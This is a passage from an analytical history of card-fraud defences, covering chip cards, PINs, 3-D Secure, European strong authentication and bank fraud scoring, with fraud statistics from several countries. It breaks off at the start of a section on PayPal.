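The United States was slow to adopt chip cards partly because phone calls there were cheap, which let terminals check each payment with the issuer. Spain's experience supports this explanation. According to Anderson and colleagues, Spanish banks required live authorisation of every payment, which cut fraud by more than French banks managed, and did so without chips.

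There was also a coordination problem, because a chip protects a payment only if the card and the terminal both use it. If chip cards account for a share c of spending, chip terminals handle a share t, and the two are independent, the protected share is c × t. If both shares are half, only a quarter of spending is protected. A bank that issues chip cards to all its customers when chip terminals handle 5 per cent of spending pays for every card but protects only about 5 per cent of their spending.

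Chip cards and terminals were expensive. Cooper and Zywicki cite estimates of about $2 for a chip card, compared with a few cents for a stripe card, and $500 to $1,000 for a terminal. The Congressional Research Service put the full US transition at $6 billion or more. Counterfeit fraud on US credit cards cost about $1.65 billion in 2011, so the investment would have taken years to pay off even if chips had stopped all of it. But delay became more expensive as other countries finished switching. Counterfeit fraud had reached $2.41 billion by 2013, and Cooper and Zywicki attribute some of the rise to Europe's chips, which pushed counterfeiters towards the largest market that still relied on stripes.

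Fees caused a separate dispute. US regulations require each debit card to work on at least two unrelated networks so that merchants can choose between them. But the big card brands own the EMV standard, and Visa and Mastercard could have decided which smaller PIN networks had access to their chips. The dispute lasted until February 2014, 20 months before the deadline, when the two companies began to license the necessary software for free through a series of agreements.

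A big retailer could gain more from lower fees than from less fraud, which helps to explain why the parties fought so hard. According to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* (2025), merchants' banks paid issuers $34.1 billion in fees on debit and prepaid cards in 2023. Those fees were about 73 basis points of spending, while fraud on cards from the larger banks cost 17.6 basis points.

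Even merchants that bought terminals in time could miss the deadline. Each terminal needed certification before it could process chip payments, and smaller merchants often remained liable for fraud while they waited for certification. In July 2016 Visa stopped issuers from charging merchants for counterfeit payments under $25, and that October it let issuers charge merchants for at most ten fraudulent payments per account. Both limits lasted until April 2018.

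### Britain's losses rose before they fell

British card fraud had grown quickly before the chip. Levi and Handley (2002) report a low of just over £83m in 1995 and nearly £300m in 2000. American Banker's *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade UK Chip Card Protections* puts the cost of the chip rollout at more than £1bn. At first the money seemed well spent, since total card fraud fell by 13 per cent in 2005. Counterfeit losses then took an unexpected path:

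| Year | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2016 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit losses (£m) | 129.7 | 98.6 | 144.3 | 169.8 | 80.9 | 47.6 | 36.9 | 12.8 | 4.7 |

Losses peaked in 2008, two years after the rollout, at 31 per cent above their 2004 level. They did not fall below that level for good until 2009, and by 2025 they were 97 per cent below the peak. The 2004 figure comes from Cooper and Zywicki, those for 2006 to 2010 from PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000*, and the rest from UK Finance.

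The increase in fraud happened mostly abroad. *Card fraud up by a quarter* reports that face-to-face fraud in British shops fell from £218.8m in 2004 to £73m in 2007. But fraud committed abroad with stolen British card details rose by 77 per cent in 2007, to about £209m. Electronic Payments International reported that, according to APACS, the vast majority of counterfeit fraud in 2008 involved criminals copying card details in Britain and using them in countries without chip cards.

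The new system had also made a copied card more valuable. British customers used to sign in shops and type their PIN only at cash machines. Once they typed it in shops as well, a criminal with a tampered-with terminal could record both the stripe data and the PIN, then withdraw cash with a copied card. Previously the criminal had to buy goods and resell them. Anderson and colleagues described this risk in 2005 and called a surge in cross-border fraud "quite predictable". They had the example of France, where fraud fell after the first chip cards and then rose again as criminals took stolen French cards to Germany and Britain.

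Britain had limited control over fraud at foreign terminals. Its banks added a marker to the stripe showing that the card has a chip, which lets chip terminals detect a swiped copy but has no effect on terminals that read only stripes. King found that most of the remaining counterfeit fraud on British cards took place in person abroad, and suggested that US adoption of chips was reducing the opportunities. Consistent with this, losses fell by about two thirds between 2016 and 2019, while US shops were installing chip terminals. UK Finance also credits the worldwide spread of chips, along with Britain's own rollout, for the fall.

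The effect lag was about three years if 2004 is the baseline. Strictly, the baseline should be the level before counterfeiting rose sharply, which is harder to find. Total card fraud was £83m in 1995, so counterfeit losses must have been lower than that, and they may not have returned to that earlier level until well after 2009.

Australia had a similar delay for a different reason. Counterfeit fraud there rose after liability shifts in 2013 and 2014 because thieves kept using cards with copied stripes at cash machines, which did not have to accept chips until the end of 2016. This fraud fell sharply in 2017.

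### Mixed results in the United States

In a February 2025 briefing, Kansas City Fed economist Fumiko Hayashi reports that US payments using both a chip card and a chip terminal rose from under 5 per cent of card-present payments in 2015 to nearly 90 per cent in 2022 for credit and ordinary debit cards. King reports that in the first fraud data after the shift, the fraud rate for in-person card payments fell from 12.2 basis points in 2015 to 9.3 in 2016.

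The Kansas City Fed briefing follows debit cards for longer and is much less encouraging. It separates two types of network. Signature-type networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, handle debit payments in the same way as credit card payments and traditionally asked for a signature. PIN networks, such as STAR and Pulse, grew out of cash machines. The rates below are losses in basis points of card-present spending:

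| Network and type of fraud | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature-type, counterfeit | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| PIN, counterfeit | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Signature-type, lost or stolen | 1.6 | not stated | 4.5 |
| PIN, lost or stolen | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

In France and Australia, by comparison, the counterfeit rate in 2021 was about 0.1 basis points.

Hayashi calculated these rates from surveys that the Federal Reserve runs every two years among larger banks, whose cards account for more than two thirds of ordinary debit spending. The surveys do not show how much of those banks' card spending took place in person, so Hayashi assumed the same split as in the whole industry. If the larger banks' customers shopped online more than average, the true card-present fraud rates were higher than the table shows. Hayashi also assumed that all fraud with lost or stolen cards happened in person,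 which overstates that category somewhat. The data exclude credit cards and end in 2021, the year the rule reached fuel pumps.

None of these limits seems large enough to explain a counterfeit rate 90 times that of France. Continued use of the magnetic stripe probably explains much of the gap. Suppose a tenth of card-present spending still used the stripe in 2021 and all counterfeit fraud occurred on those payments. An overall rate of 9.1 basis points would then mean a rate of about 91 on stripe payments. In 2015, when nearly all payments used the stripe, that rate was about 9.5. This rough calculation suggests that the chip protected the payments that used it, while thieves concentrated on the rest.

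Hayashi suggests that skimming, the use of hidden readers to copy stripes, contributed to the rise after 2017. The evidence for this is thin, because the sharp increase in skimmed cards that the analytics company FICO recorded came in 2022 and 2023, after the series ends. Fuel pumps are another likely cause. In the earlier study by Hayashi and colleagues, merchants' fraud losses at petrol stations rose from 1.3 to 5.3 basis points after the rule took effect elsewhere. They interpret this as a sign that thieves were attacking the stripe while they still could. This is plausible, but the postponement applied only to the pumps, so part of the increase may have come from terminals in the stations' shops.

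When a chip terminal falls back to reading the stripe of a counterfeit card, the issuer generally pays, so the merchant has little reason to object. The issuer can refuse fallback payments, but it will then also turn away real customers whose chips have failed. In 2005, Anderson and colleagues estimated that chips failed for several per cent of cardholders a year, though chips may have become more reliable since.

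### Who ended up paying

The liability shift moved losses to merchants. On signature-type debit networks in 2021, card-present fraud cost merchants 7.9 basis points and issuers 4.3, according to the Kansas City Fed briefing. Issuers' losses had fallen even though total fraud had risen. On PIN networks, issuers still lost more than merchants, and both lost less than in 2017.

Hayashi and colleagues had expected merchants' extra losses to shrink as more merchants installed terminals, but this had not happened on the signature-type networks by 2021. Merchants with terminals had done what the liability shift required, so the remaining losses presumably fell mainly on those without them. The data do not separate the two groups.

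Cardholders' losses also rose, jumping to 2.5 basis points on signature-type networks in 2021, although neither the law nor the networks' refund promises had changed. Customers may have been reporting thefts later, or banks may have become stricter about refunds. In the Federal Reserve's figures for 2023, which include online payments, cardholders bore 21.8 per cent of fraud losses on debit and prepaid cards, up from less than 2 per cent in 2011. Prepaid cards had an exceptionally high fraud rate in 2023, 313 basis points, so the average may exaggerate the share borne by people with ordinary bank cards. Even so, the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that US customers almost never pay for card fraud.

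### Should the United States have required PINs?

Britain and France introduced chips with PINs. US credit card networks and signature debit networks kept signatures instead, then dropped the signature requirement in 2018. Large retailers including Walmart and Kroger had campaigned and sued for PINs. Cooper and Zywicki argued in 2017 that a PIN requirement would cost more than it was worth.

The case against adding PINs to chip cards starts with how little fraud they would prevent. Lost and stolen cards accounted for about 9 per cent of US card fraud losses, and the consultancy Aite Group estimated that PINs would prevent only 2 to 2.5 per cent of fraud. It also put the direct cost to merchants and issuers at more than $7 billion, excluding slower queues, forgotten PINs and the burden on very small traders who take cards with a phone attachment. A PIN can also make a theft worse, because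 a criminal who learns it can empty the account at a cash machine. The average fraudulent payment was about twice as large on PIN debit as on signature debit.

One US issuer reportedly tried chip cards with PINs on a sample of customers and saw card use fall by 8 per cent. This shows that people dislike PINs when they have an easier card to use. It is much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a national requirement, since every other card would then need a PIN too.

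British criminals adapted to PINs by watching people type them and then stealing the card, but this did not cancel out the benefit. Losses on lost and stolen cards fell from £114.4m in 2004 to £44.4m in 2010, then rose to £74.1m in 2015. Cooper and Zywicki, who use Britain to argue that criminals soon adapt, describe the 2015 losses as higher than before PINs, although the 2004 figure is their own. UK Finance reports £109.8m for 2025, still slightly lower than in 2004. Card spending had roughly tripled by then, so these losses fell from about 3 basis points of all card spending to about 1.

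The US data after 2015 also weaken the claim that stolen cards are a minor issue. The rate of fraud from lost or stolen cards nearly tripled on signature-type debit networks, from 1.6 to 4.5 basis points. On PIN networks it rose only from 1.1 to 1.6, even though some of them had begun to allow small payments without a PIN.

That comparison probably overstates what a PIN requirement would achieve. The two types of network serve different mixes of shops and customers. More importantly, most US debit cards work on both, so a thief who doesn't know the PIN can choose a payment that doesn't need one. Some of the fraud on signature-type networks may therefore have moved there because PIN networks require a PIN. If every payment in a shop needed a PIN, some of those thieves would give up and others would shop online with the stolen card's details.

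Whether PINs would have paid for themselves depends heavily on fraud that the data leave out. Card-present debit and prepaid spending on signature-type networks came to at least $1.2 trillion in 2023, judging from the Federal Reserve's totals. If PINs had cut the lost-or-stolen fraud rate from 4.5 basis points to the PIN networks' 1.6, they would have saved roughly $350 million a year. At that rate it would take 20 years to recover $7 billion, which supports Cooper and Zywicki's scepticism. But the $7 billion would also have bought PINs for credit cards, which the saving and the fraud rates exclude. If fraud on stolen credit cards followed the same trend as on debit cards, the investment would have paid off considerably sooner.

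The retailers' motives don't settle whether they were right about stolen cards either. Cooper and Zywicki suspect that large merchants wanted PINs mainly to steer customers towards cheaper debit networks. Merchants do have that incentive with cards from small banks, for which the average fee in 2023 was 27 cents on PIN networks and 62 cents on signature-type ones. But for most payments on larger banks' cards, which are subject to a federal fee cap, the PIN networks cost slightly more, at 24 cents against 22.

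The network comparison is even weaker evidence about counterfeit fraud. PIN networks had less of it in 2015, before most chip terminals arrived, and a PIN makes a copied stripe harder to use unless the thief has also recorded the PIN. The fall from 3.2 to 1.7 basis points could reflect chips, PINs or a change in where people used their cards. To separate these causes, researchers would need fraud rates for the same kinds of shop, split by whether the customer used a PIN and whether the payment used the chip or the stripe. The Federal Reserve doesn't publish that breakdown in its surveys.

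## Identity checks for online card payments

Once British shops had chip terminals, many thieves switched to using stolen card numbers online, by phone or by post. APACS put losses from this card-not-present fraud at £150.8m in 2004 and £290.5m in 2007. The rise of about £140m nearly matches the £146m fall in face-to-face fraud in British shops over the same three years. Fraud seems to have moved from shops to remote payments, though some of the rise would have happened anyway as online shopping grew.

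Other early adopters had similar problems. Remote fraud in France rose after the country moved to EMV. In Australia, card-not-present fraud jumped in 2014, just after the liability shifts, and by 2017 it made up 85 per cent of all card fraud losses, according to King.

### The missing surge in the United States

Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, looked for the same jump in US debit card data and did not find it. The rates are in basis points of card-not-present spending:

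| Type of network | 2013 | 2015 | Change, 2015 to 2017 | Change, 2017 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature-type | 14.3 | 16.9 | up by less than 2 | up by slightly more than 2 |
| PIN | 2.1 | 8.5 | up by less than 3 | down |

On both types of network, the rate rose faster in the two years before the chip liability shift than in the two years after it.

Hayashi offers two explanations. One is that thieves had little reason to move online, because copied stripes still worked in many US shops and most stolen cards could be used without a PIN. The other is that the United States switched to chips late, and by 2015 its networks, issuers and merchants had already bought online fraud tools. When Britain and France switched, online shopping was too small to justify much spending on such tools. The US rate was lower than the rates in Australia and France, which stayed above 20 basis points until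 2019 and 2020 respectively.

Both explanations could be true. If thieves stayed in shops because the stripe still worked, the surge should arrive as the stripe disappears, but if better defences kept them out, it may never come. There is little later evidence to settle this. An industry survey by the debit network Pulse found that the average rate rose from 26.1 basis points in 2019 to 41.6 in 2023, but that average counts every bank equally, regardless of size.

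The finding also covers only debit cards. King reports Federal Reserve figures that include credit cards, and these show the remote fraud rate rising from 15.5 to 18.7 basis points between 2015 and 2016, while the in-person rate fell. That is only one year of change, but it looks much more like what happened in Britain. Losses can also grow quickly when the fraud rate rises slowly. Card-not-present spending on the signature-type debit networks grew from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021, so losses must have grown at least fivefold.

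### Security codes and address checks

The earliest defences checked whether the buyer had the card in hand or knew where its owner lived. In the late 1990s the card networks began printing a short security code on each card, usually three digits on the back. The issuer calculates the code from the card number and expiry date with a secret key. The code is not on the magnetic stripe, so a hidden card reader doesn't capture it. Card industry rules also forbid shops to keep it after the payment, so hackers shouldn't find it in stolen customer records.

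An address check compares the numbers in the billing address the buyer typed with those in the issuer's records. The issuer reports a full match, a partial match or none, and the merchant decides whether to go ahead. Honest customers who have just moved can fail the check.

Both checks rely on information that stays the same from one purchase to the next, so a customer who types it all into a fake shop gives the criminal everything needed to pass them. Criminals also sell these details in bundles, sometimes with the victim's bank login. The consumer organisation Which? cites estimates that sellers posted 142 million stolen card records on the dark web in 2025. Hayashi notes that some US debit purchases still depend on the printed code and the billing address.

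### One purchase through 3-D Secure

Visa launched 3-D Secure in 2001, and the other large networks adopted it under their own brand names. It lets the card's issuer, which knows the customer, check the buyer's identity during an online purchase. The "3-D" stands for three domains: the issuer's systems, the acquirer's and merchant's, and the network systems that connect them.

Suppose a customer buys the £60 shoes online. In the current version of the protocol:

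1. The customer enters the card details. The shop's software sends an authentication request to the card network's directory server, with the amount, the shop's name, the delivery address and details of the customer's device.
2. The directory server identifies the issuer from the card number and forwards the request to the issuer's authentication system.
3. The issuer estimates the risk. If the purchase looks normal, it confirms the customer's identity without asking anything, and the process skips to step 5.
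4. If the issuer has doubts, the checkout page opens a window from the issuer. The customer enters a one-time passcode or approves the purchase in the bank's app.
5. The issuer sends back the result with a cryptographic code that is valid only for this purchase.
6. The shop adds that code to an ordinary authorisation request. The issuer checks the code, looks at the balance and approves or refuses the payment.

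If a customer later reports a 3-D Secure purchase as fraud, the issuer generally bears the loss instead of the merchant. This liability shift was the main attraction for merchants.

### Why shops avoided the first version

The original protocol had no equivalent of the silent approval in step 3. It sent most buyers to a page from their bank where they had to enter a password. Many had never set one and had to create one during the purchase. The bank's page often appeared inside the shop's page with no visible web address, so customers could not easily tell whether it was genuine. Murdoch and Anderson complained in 2010 that this taught people to type bank passwords into unfamiliar pages.

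Some customers abandoned their purchases because of the check, and the shop lost those sales. Even a few lost sales can outweigh the savings on fraud. In 2021, US merchants on signature-type debit networks lost an average of 13.4 basis points of their online sales to fraud. For a shop with that loss rate and 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, 3-D Secure can save at most $134 per $100,000 of sales. Losing $670 of sales would cancel that saving. If orders are of similar size, the shop is worse off once the check causes more than about one customer in 150 to abandon a purchase.

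Good public measurements of how many customers did so are hard to find. Ravelin's *Global Payments Report 2026*, from a company that sells fraud-detection software, reports that 3-D Secure's success rate in North America was 61 per cent in the first seven months of 2024 and 85 per cent a year later. These figures concern the redesigned protocol, and a check may fail because it blocked a thief, because of a technical fault, or because the customer lost patience. Still, they suggest that US merchants had reason to worry about lost sales as recently as 2024.

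US issuers had little reason to push for change either. Their card-not-present losses on signature-type debit networks stayed at about 4 basis points from 2011 to 2021, while merchants' losses rose from 10.0 to 15.0 basis points by 2019 before easing.

Britain and France made more progress because the card industry or the central bank organised it. According to *Remote Card Payment Fraud*, an earlier Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City briefing by Hayashi, British acquirers offered merchants incentives to join, and issuers and networks let merchants choose the check according to the risk. Nearly 70 per cent of British online merchants used 3-D Secure by 2013. In France the central bank led the campaign, published the fraud figures and brought banks and merchants together to work out how to lose fewer sales. By 2019, 75 per cent of French online merchants had enrolled. But a merchant could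 enrol and still skip the check on most purchases. In 2017, when 73 per cent of French merchants supported 3-D Secure, it covered only 41 per cent of card-not-present payments.

Hayashi concluded that strong leadership by a national body was key to reducing remote fraud. That may be right, but the evidence is limited. The briefing covers three countries that publish regular fraud data, and a country with an active coordinating body is more likely to publish such data. Britain's remote fraud rate also stayed at around 12 basis points between 2015 and 2019.

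EMVCo, the standards body that the card networks own, published a redesigned protocol in 2016. It worked inside phone apps and gave issuers far more information about each purchase, so they could approve most purchases without asking the cardholder to do anything. The networks retired the original protocol in October 2022, 21 years after its launch.

### Europe makes the check compulsory

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive required strong customer authentication for most electronic payments, rather than leaving the choice to merchants. Customers must provide at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. For remote payments, the resulting authentication code must also be specific to the amount and the payee, so a criminal can't reuse a code for a £10 book to buy a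 £900 laptop.

The law took more than six years to reach every British online shop:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2015 | The EU adopts the directive |
| March 2018 | The EU publishes the technical standards |
| 14 September 2019 | The standards take effect, but regulators hold off enforcing them for online card payments |
| 31 December 2020 | Extended EU deadline |
| 14 March 2022 | British deadline, after postponements from March and September 2021 |

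Regulators postponed enforcement, first because too many merchants and banks weren't ready and then because of the pandemic. France didn't expect high compliance until early 2021. Because of these delays, sources disagree about when the rule began. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) says 2020, while others use the legal date of September 2019.

The standards contain exemptions, partly to protect sales. Banks can skip the check for some small payments and for repeat payments to the same payee. They can also skip it when their own analysis finds a low risk, up to a limit that depends on their fraud rate. For remote card payments, the limit is €100 if the bank or acquirer has a fraud rate of at most 13 basis points, €250 if the rate is at most 6, and €500 if it is at most 1. This gives acquirers a commercial reason to drop merchants with high fraud, because a higher overall fraud rate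 means more checks for all their other customers. The requirement does not apply to some payments, including phone orders and subscription charges that the merchant starts under an earlier agreement.

The decision lag depends on what counts as a decision. Criminals used stolen card numbers by phone and post before the web existed, but the online trade was clearly under way by May 1997, when the FBI arrested a man selling about 100,000 card numbers stolen over the internet. The card networks produced an optional standard about four years after that arrest, and the EU adopted a binding rule more than 18 years after it. The rollout lag was roughly five years in the EU and six in Britain. The effect lag is unknown because nobody has a reliable online fraud rate from before the wave.

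India was much quicker than Europe. Its central bank ordered a second check on domestic online card payments in February 2009, and the rule took effect that August. India had far fewer online shops to convert than Europe did ten years later, which suggests that an early rule can be much cheaper to roll out. But the Indian rule did not cover purchases from foreign merchants, and European law has a similar gap.

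### Fraud with and without strong authentication

The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) compares card payments made with and without strong authentication across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). In 2024 the fraud rate within the area was twice as high without strong authentication as with it. For payments to recipients outside the area, where the law may not require the check, it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number. In the first half of 2025, Cypriot card payments lost 1.1 basis points to fraud with strong authentication and 3.7 without it, according to Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026).

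These ratios do not measure how much fraud the check prevents, because banks choose which payments to exempt. Contactless payments in shops usually skip the check and have little fraud, which makes the unchecked group look safer, while phone orders make it look more dangerous. For bank transfers, the fraud rate is even higher with strong authentication than without it, largely because companies' secure payment systems and transfers between a customer's own accounts are exempt.

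French data separate the types of remote payment. The rates below, in basis points, come from Banque de France's *OSMP Présentation du rapport annuel 2025* (2026):

| French card payments | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All internet payments | 15.5 | 12.4 |
| With strong authentication | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Exempt, but sent through 3-D Secure | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Exempt, outside 3-D Secure | 38.6 | 30.5 |
| Started by the merchant | 31.4 | 22.2 |
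| Phone and postal orders | 27.1 | 32.2 |

Payments that went through 3-D Secure with an exemption had less fraud than payments where the customer completed a check. The issuer had seen the details and judged the risk low, usually correctly. Exempt payments that bypassed 3-D Secure had nearly six times as much fraud. Much of the benefit may therefore come from sending the issuer good information, with the passcode or fingerprint reserved for doubtful cases.

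Results across Europe were less encouraging. In the EBA and ECB data, remote card payments exempted from identity checks after a risk analysis lost 8 to 9 basis points to fraud in 2024, about the same as the average for all remote card payments. Banks and acquirers were apparently not very good at identifying the safer payments. A quarter of unchecked remote payments were instead reported as outside the law's scope, and the EBA and ECB think this share needs investigating.

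### Declines in France and Australia

France's remote fraud rate was falling well before the law took effect. At French merchants it fell from 31.4 basis points in 2015 to 20.1 in 2019, as 3-D Secure spread voluntarily. The Banque de France (2026) credits the latest fall to a plan its payment security committee began in June 2024, aimed at remote payments outside 3-D Secure. In the table, the rate fell by about a fifth on exempt payments outside 3-D Secure and by only a tenth on authenticated ones, which supports this explanation. Fraud on all French cards reached a record low of 4.7 basis points in 2025.

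The fraud rate on phone and postal orders rose instead. It had dropped to 24.6 basis points in the first half of 2025, so it must have been much higher in the second half. Criminals may have moved to these orders as the online gaps closed, but one bad half-year is not enough to show that.

Australia's payments industry body, AusPayNet, introduced a framework in July 2019 that requires merchants to use strong authentication if their fraud repeatedly exceeds both 20 basis points and A$50,000 a quarter. The limit for issuers is 15 basis points. Two thirds of the merchants that had exceeded the limit quickly got back below it. As with the chip liability shift, a shop with little fraud can leave its checkout unchanged.

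Card-not-present fraud on Australian cards dropped from 23.9 basis points in 2018 to 17.1 in 2019. The framework can explain at most part of that drop, because it was in force for only half of 2019 and the rate at Australian merchants had peaked in 2017. The longer record is stronger evidence that the framework helped. AusPayNet's *Australian Payment Fraud Report 2024* (2024) found that domestic card-not-present fraud had fallen by almost a quarter since 2019, even though people were spending more online. The domestic rate was 9.7 basis points in 2024 and 7.5 in the year to June 2025, each a record low at the time.

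The framework doesn't cover purchases from foreign merchants, and fraud on them overtook domestic fraud in 2023. In the year to June 2025, the fraud rate on these purchases was 107.5 basis points, according to AusPayNet, about 14 times the domestic rate. Overseas spending was 3 per cent of all spending on Australian cards in 2024, but overseas card-not-present fraud accounted for half of all card fraud losses. European cards have the same weakness. In 2024, their fraud rate was about 17 times higher on payments to recipients outside the European Economic Area than on domestic payments.

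### How criminals obtained the passcodes

British banks mostly met the new requirement by texting customers a one-time passcode. The phone that received the text counted as something the customer possessed. But a customer can read the code out to somebody else, and criminals soon learned to ask customers for their codes.

Suppose a criminal has a customer's card details and phone number, and starts to add the card to a digital wallet on their own phone. The issuer texts a code to the customer. The criminal calls the customer, claims to be from the bank's fraud team and says the code is needed to cancel a suspicious payment. If the customer reads it out, the criminal can activate the card in the wallet. They can then approve many purchases, including some in shops, with their own fingerprint and without another code. The issuer sees two valid factors each time.

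UK Finance describes this as a common method, based on intelligence from its members. It doesn't say how many cases involve a passcode. Its figures for card-not-present fraud do show a large change in the size of the average theft:

| Year | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases (millions) | 1.44 | 2.05 | 2.43 | 2.13 | 2.83 | 3.20 |
| Losses (£m) | 432.3 | 506.4 | 412.5 | 360.5 | 412.5 | 423.5 |
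| Average loss (£) | 300 | 247 | 170 | 169 | 146 | 132 |

UK Finance credits strong authentication with reducing the average loss, but more than three quarters of the fall had happened by 2021, before Britain fully enforced the rule, although some banks were already applying it. Better fraud scoring and the growth of small online purchases probably also helped. The exemptions may also have encouraged criminals to keep their purchases small.

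The number of cases is a better guide to how long the protection lasted. Cases and losses each fell by about an eighth between 2021 and 2023. Cases then rose by half over the next two years, to the highest number on record. If strong authentication caused the earlier fall, criminals took about two years to get round a measure that had taken more than six years to introduce.

Not all criminals use passcodes to get around the check. Some set up a fake shop on social media and advertise a cheap product. When a customer orders it, the criminal buys the product from a real shop with somebody else's card and keeps the customer's money. The customer receives the goods and has no reason to complain. Others use merchants abroad. Which? reports that overseas acquirers processed 75 per cent of British card-not-present fraud linked to online sales in 2024. Some of those acquirers are in the EU, where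 strong authentication applies, so the figure doesn't show how much fraud avoided the check.

A customer who gives away a code may also find it harder to get a refund, because the bank can argue that they were grossly negligent. UK Finance says that banks refund almost all victims of remote purchase fraud. But across the European Economic Area, customers bore 38 per cent of card fraud losses in 2024, and in some countries more than 87 per cent. The EBA and ECB do not break these losses down by cause, so it is unclear how much passcodes contributed to them.

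### Replacing the texted code

Several regulators have decided that texted codes are no longer good enough. In July 2024 Singapore's central bank and banking association announced that the major retail banks would, within three months, stop using one-time passcodes for account logins by customers who had activated a digital token on their phone. The change did not cover card purchases. Banks in the United Arab Emirates began phasing out texted and emailed codes in July 2025, under a central bank instruction to finish by the end of March 2026.

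India was less prescriptive. Its central bank's rules, issued on 25 September 2025 and in force since 1 April 2026, still allow texted codes but encourage banks to use other methods. They require two factors for most digital payments, at least one of them unique to the transaction. They also set a deadline of 1 October 2026 for card issuers to be able to check one-off online purchases from foreign merchants when the merchant or its acquirer requests it. This begins to close the gap left in 2009.

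Banks usually replace texted codes with an approval in their app. The app can show the shop and the amount, or warn that somebody is adding the card to a new phone, and the customer has no code to read out. Criminals who take over the customer's phone number can intercept texts but not the app approval. Passkeys, which are cryptographic keys stored on the customer's device, also prevent fake pages from collecting anything useful, because they work only with the genuine website or app. But a caller who can persuade someone to read out a code may also persuade them to press "approve". The warning on the screen makes that harder, but nobody has yet published fraud rates that show by how much.

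Britain is loosening its rules at the same time. According to Which?, the Home Office has announced plans to repeal the technical standards on strong authentication so that firms can adopt new technology and apply lighter checks to low-risk payments. The French figures suggest that lighter checks can work when the issuer receives full details of the purchase. They also show much more fraud on payments that bypass 3-D Secure. A merchant worried about lost sales would have good reason to bypass it if the new rules allowed it.

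## Fraud scoring and data sharing between banks

When a bank approves an online card purchase without asking for a passcode, it relies on a fraud score, which estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The bank can change how it calculates the score without replacing cards or terminals or changing the law, so scoring can respond to new fraud faster than most other defences. Scoring works much less well when a criminal persuades the real customer to pay. Banks have tried to fix this by sharing data with each other and with phone companies, but sharing between banks has been slow.

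### How a bank scores one payment

Suppose a customer who mostly buys groceries and train tickets appears to order a £900 laptop from an unfamiliar phone, for delivery to a new address. The scoring system looks for patterns seen in earlier fraud. It also compares the order with the customer's usual shops, amounts, devices and locations. *AI for fraud detection*, a guide from the large online payments company Stripe, lists these four inputs.

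A simple system starts from the overall fraud rate and adjusts it for each clue. Say that one online payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, that an unfamiliar phone is 20 times as common in fraudulent payments as in honest ones, and that a new delivery address is five times as common. The odds of fraud are then:

(1/999) × 20 × 5 ≈ 0.1

That is a probability of about 9 per cent. The calculation assumes that the clues are independent. They often aren't, so modern systems use past payments to work out which combinations matter.

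Whether the bank should act on a 9 per cent risk depends on the size of the payment. Let p be the probability of fraud, L the loss if the payment goes through and c the cost of bothering an honest customer. Stepping in is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, or equivalently when p is above c/(c + L). If c is £10, the threshold is about 1 per cent for the laptop and 33 per cent for a £20 purchase. The bank should therefore question the laptop order but approve a £20 order with the same score.

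Sending a question to the customer's phone is less disruptive than refusing a payment, so a bank can question payments with moderate fraud scores and refuse only those with high scores. It can also delay a transfer while staff call the customer. Some British firms told Frontier Economics that they had replaced simple limits on payment size with checks that also depended on the customer's risk and the likely type of scam.

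### Honest payments stopped for each fraud caught

Fraud is so rare that even an accurate system mostly stops honest people. APP scams took about £116 of every £1m sent through Faster Payments in the year from October 2024. As a round-number example, take one million transfers that include 100 scams, and a system that catches 60 of them:

| Share of honest payments flagged | Honest payments stopped | Honest payments stopped per scam caught |
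|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,999 | 167 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 17 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 300 | 5 |

The system in the top row correctly allows 99 per cent of honest payments, yet it stops 167 honest payments for each scam it catches. Catching 90 scams instead of 60 would only reduce that to 111. The ratio also gets worse as fraud falls, and would double if the number of scams halved and the system stayed the same.

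### Neural networks in the 1990s

The software company HNC introduced Falcon, its system for detecting credit card fraud, in September 1992, according to a company announcement (HNC 1993). Falcon used a neural network, a program that adjusts numerical weights until its output matches past examples. It combined a model of each cardholder's habits with a general model trained on fraud data from all of HNC's clients.

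American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* gives early results from Mellon Bank, which used a rival system made by Nestor. Mellon's old software flagged any account with more than four transactions in a day. Staff investigated up to 1,000 alerts and made about 150 calls a day, but found only one fraud a week. Seven months after the bank installed the neural network, staff were getting about 400 alerts and making 120 calls a day, and they found four frauds a day. Calls per fraud found fell from about 1,050 to 30. Mellon expected its fraud losses for 1993 to fall by 40 per cent, but did not say how much fraud either system missed.

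HNC said a bank could install Falcon in 30 to 60 days and usually recovered the cost within a year. The industry as a whole took much longer to adopt it. Falcon had nine major clients in about 1993. Before the end of the decade, its clients included 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers and most of the top 50 in the United States, according to American Banker's *Card Briefs*. By October 2001, HNC's products helped screen 85 per cent of US credit card transactions, according to CU Times' *Major vendor now bids to throw neural net over money launderers* (2001).

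That rollout may not have been much faster than the six or seven years that chip cards later took in the United States. But Falcon protected a bank straight away, whereas a bank that issued chip cards had to wait for shops to install terminals.

The effect on total fraud is uncertain. FICO's *Infographic*, from the company that later bought HNC, shows US credit card fraud losses falling from 0.18 per cent in 1992 to 0.052 per cent in 2012, and attributes the fall to many causes. Machine Learning Times reports that almost 1 per cent of card transactions were fraudulent in 1992, more than five times FICO's rate, although one figure may be based on the number of payments and the other on their value.

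### PayPal's fraud losses in 2000 and 2001

PayPal let people send money by email, and it grew from about 10,000 users at the start of 2000 to a million by Easter, according to Salon (2001). Criminals funded payments with stolen card numbers, often in bulk and with automated software. When the real cardholders complained, the card networks charged the payments back to PayPal. PayPal therefore had a strong reason to stop the fraud, and it controlled the system the criminals were using.

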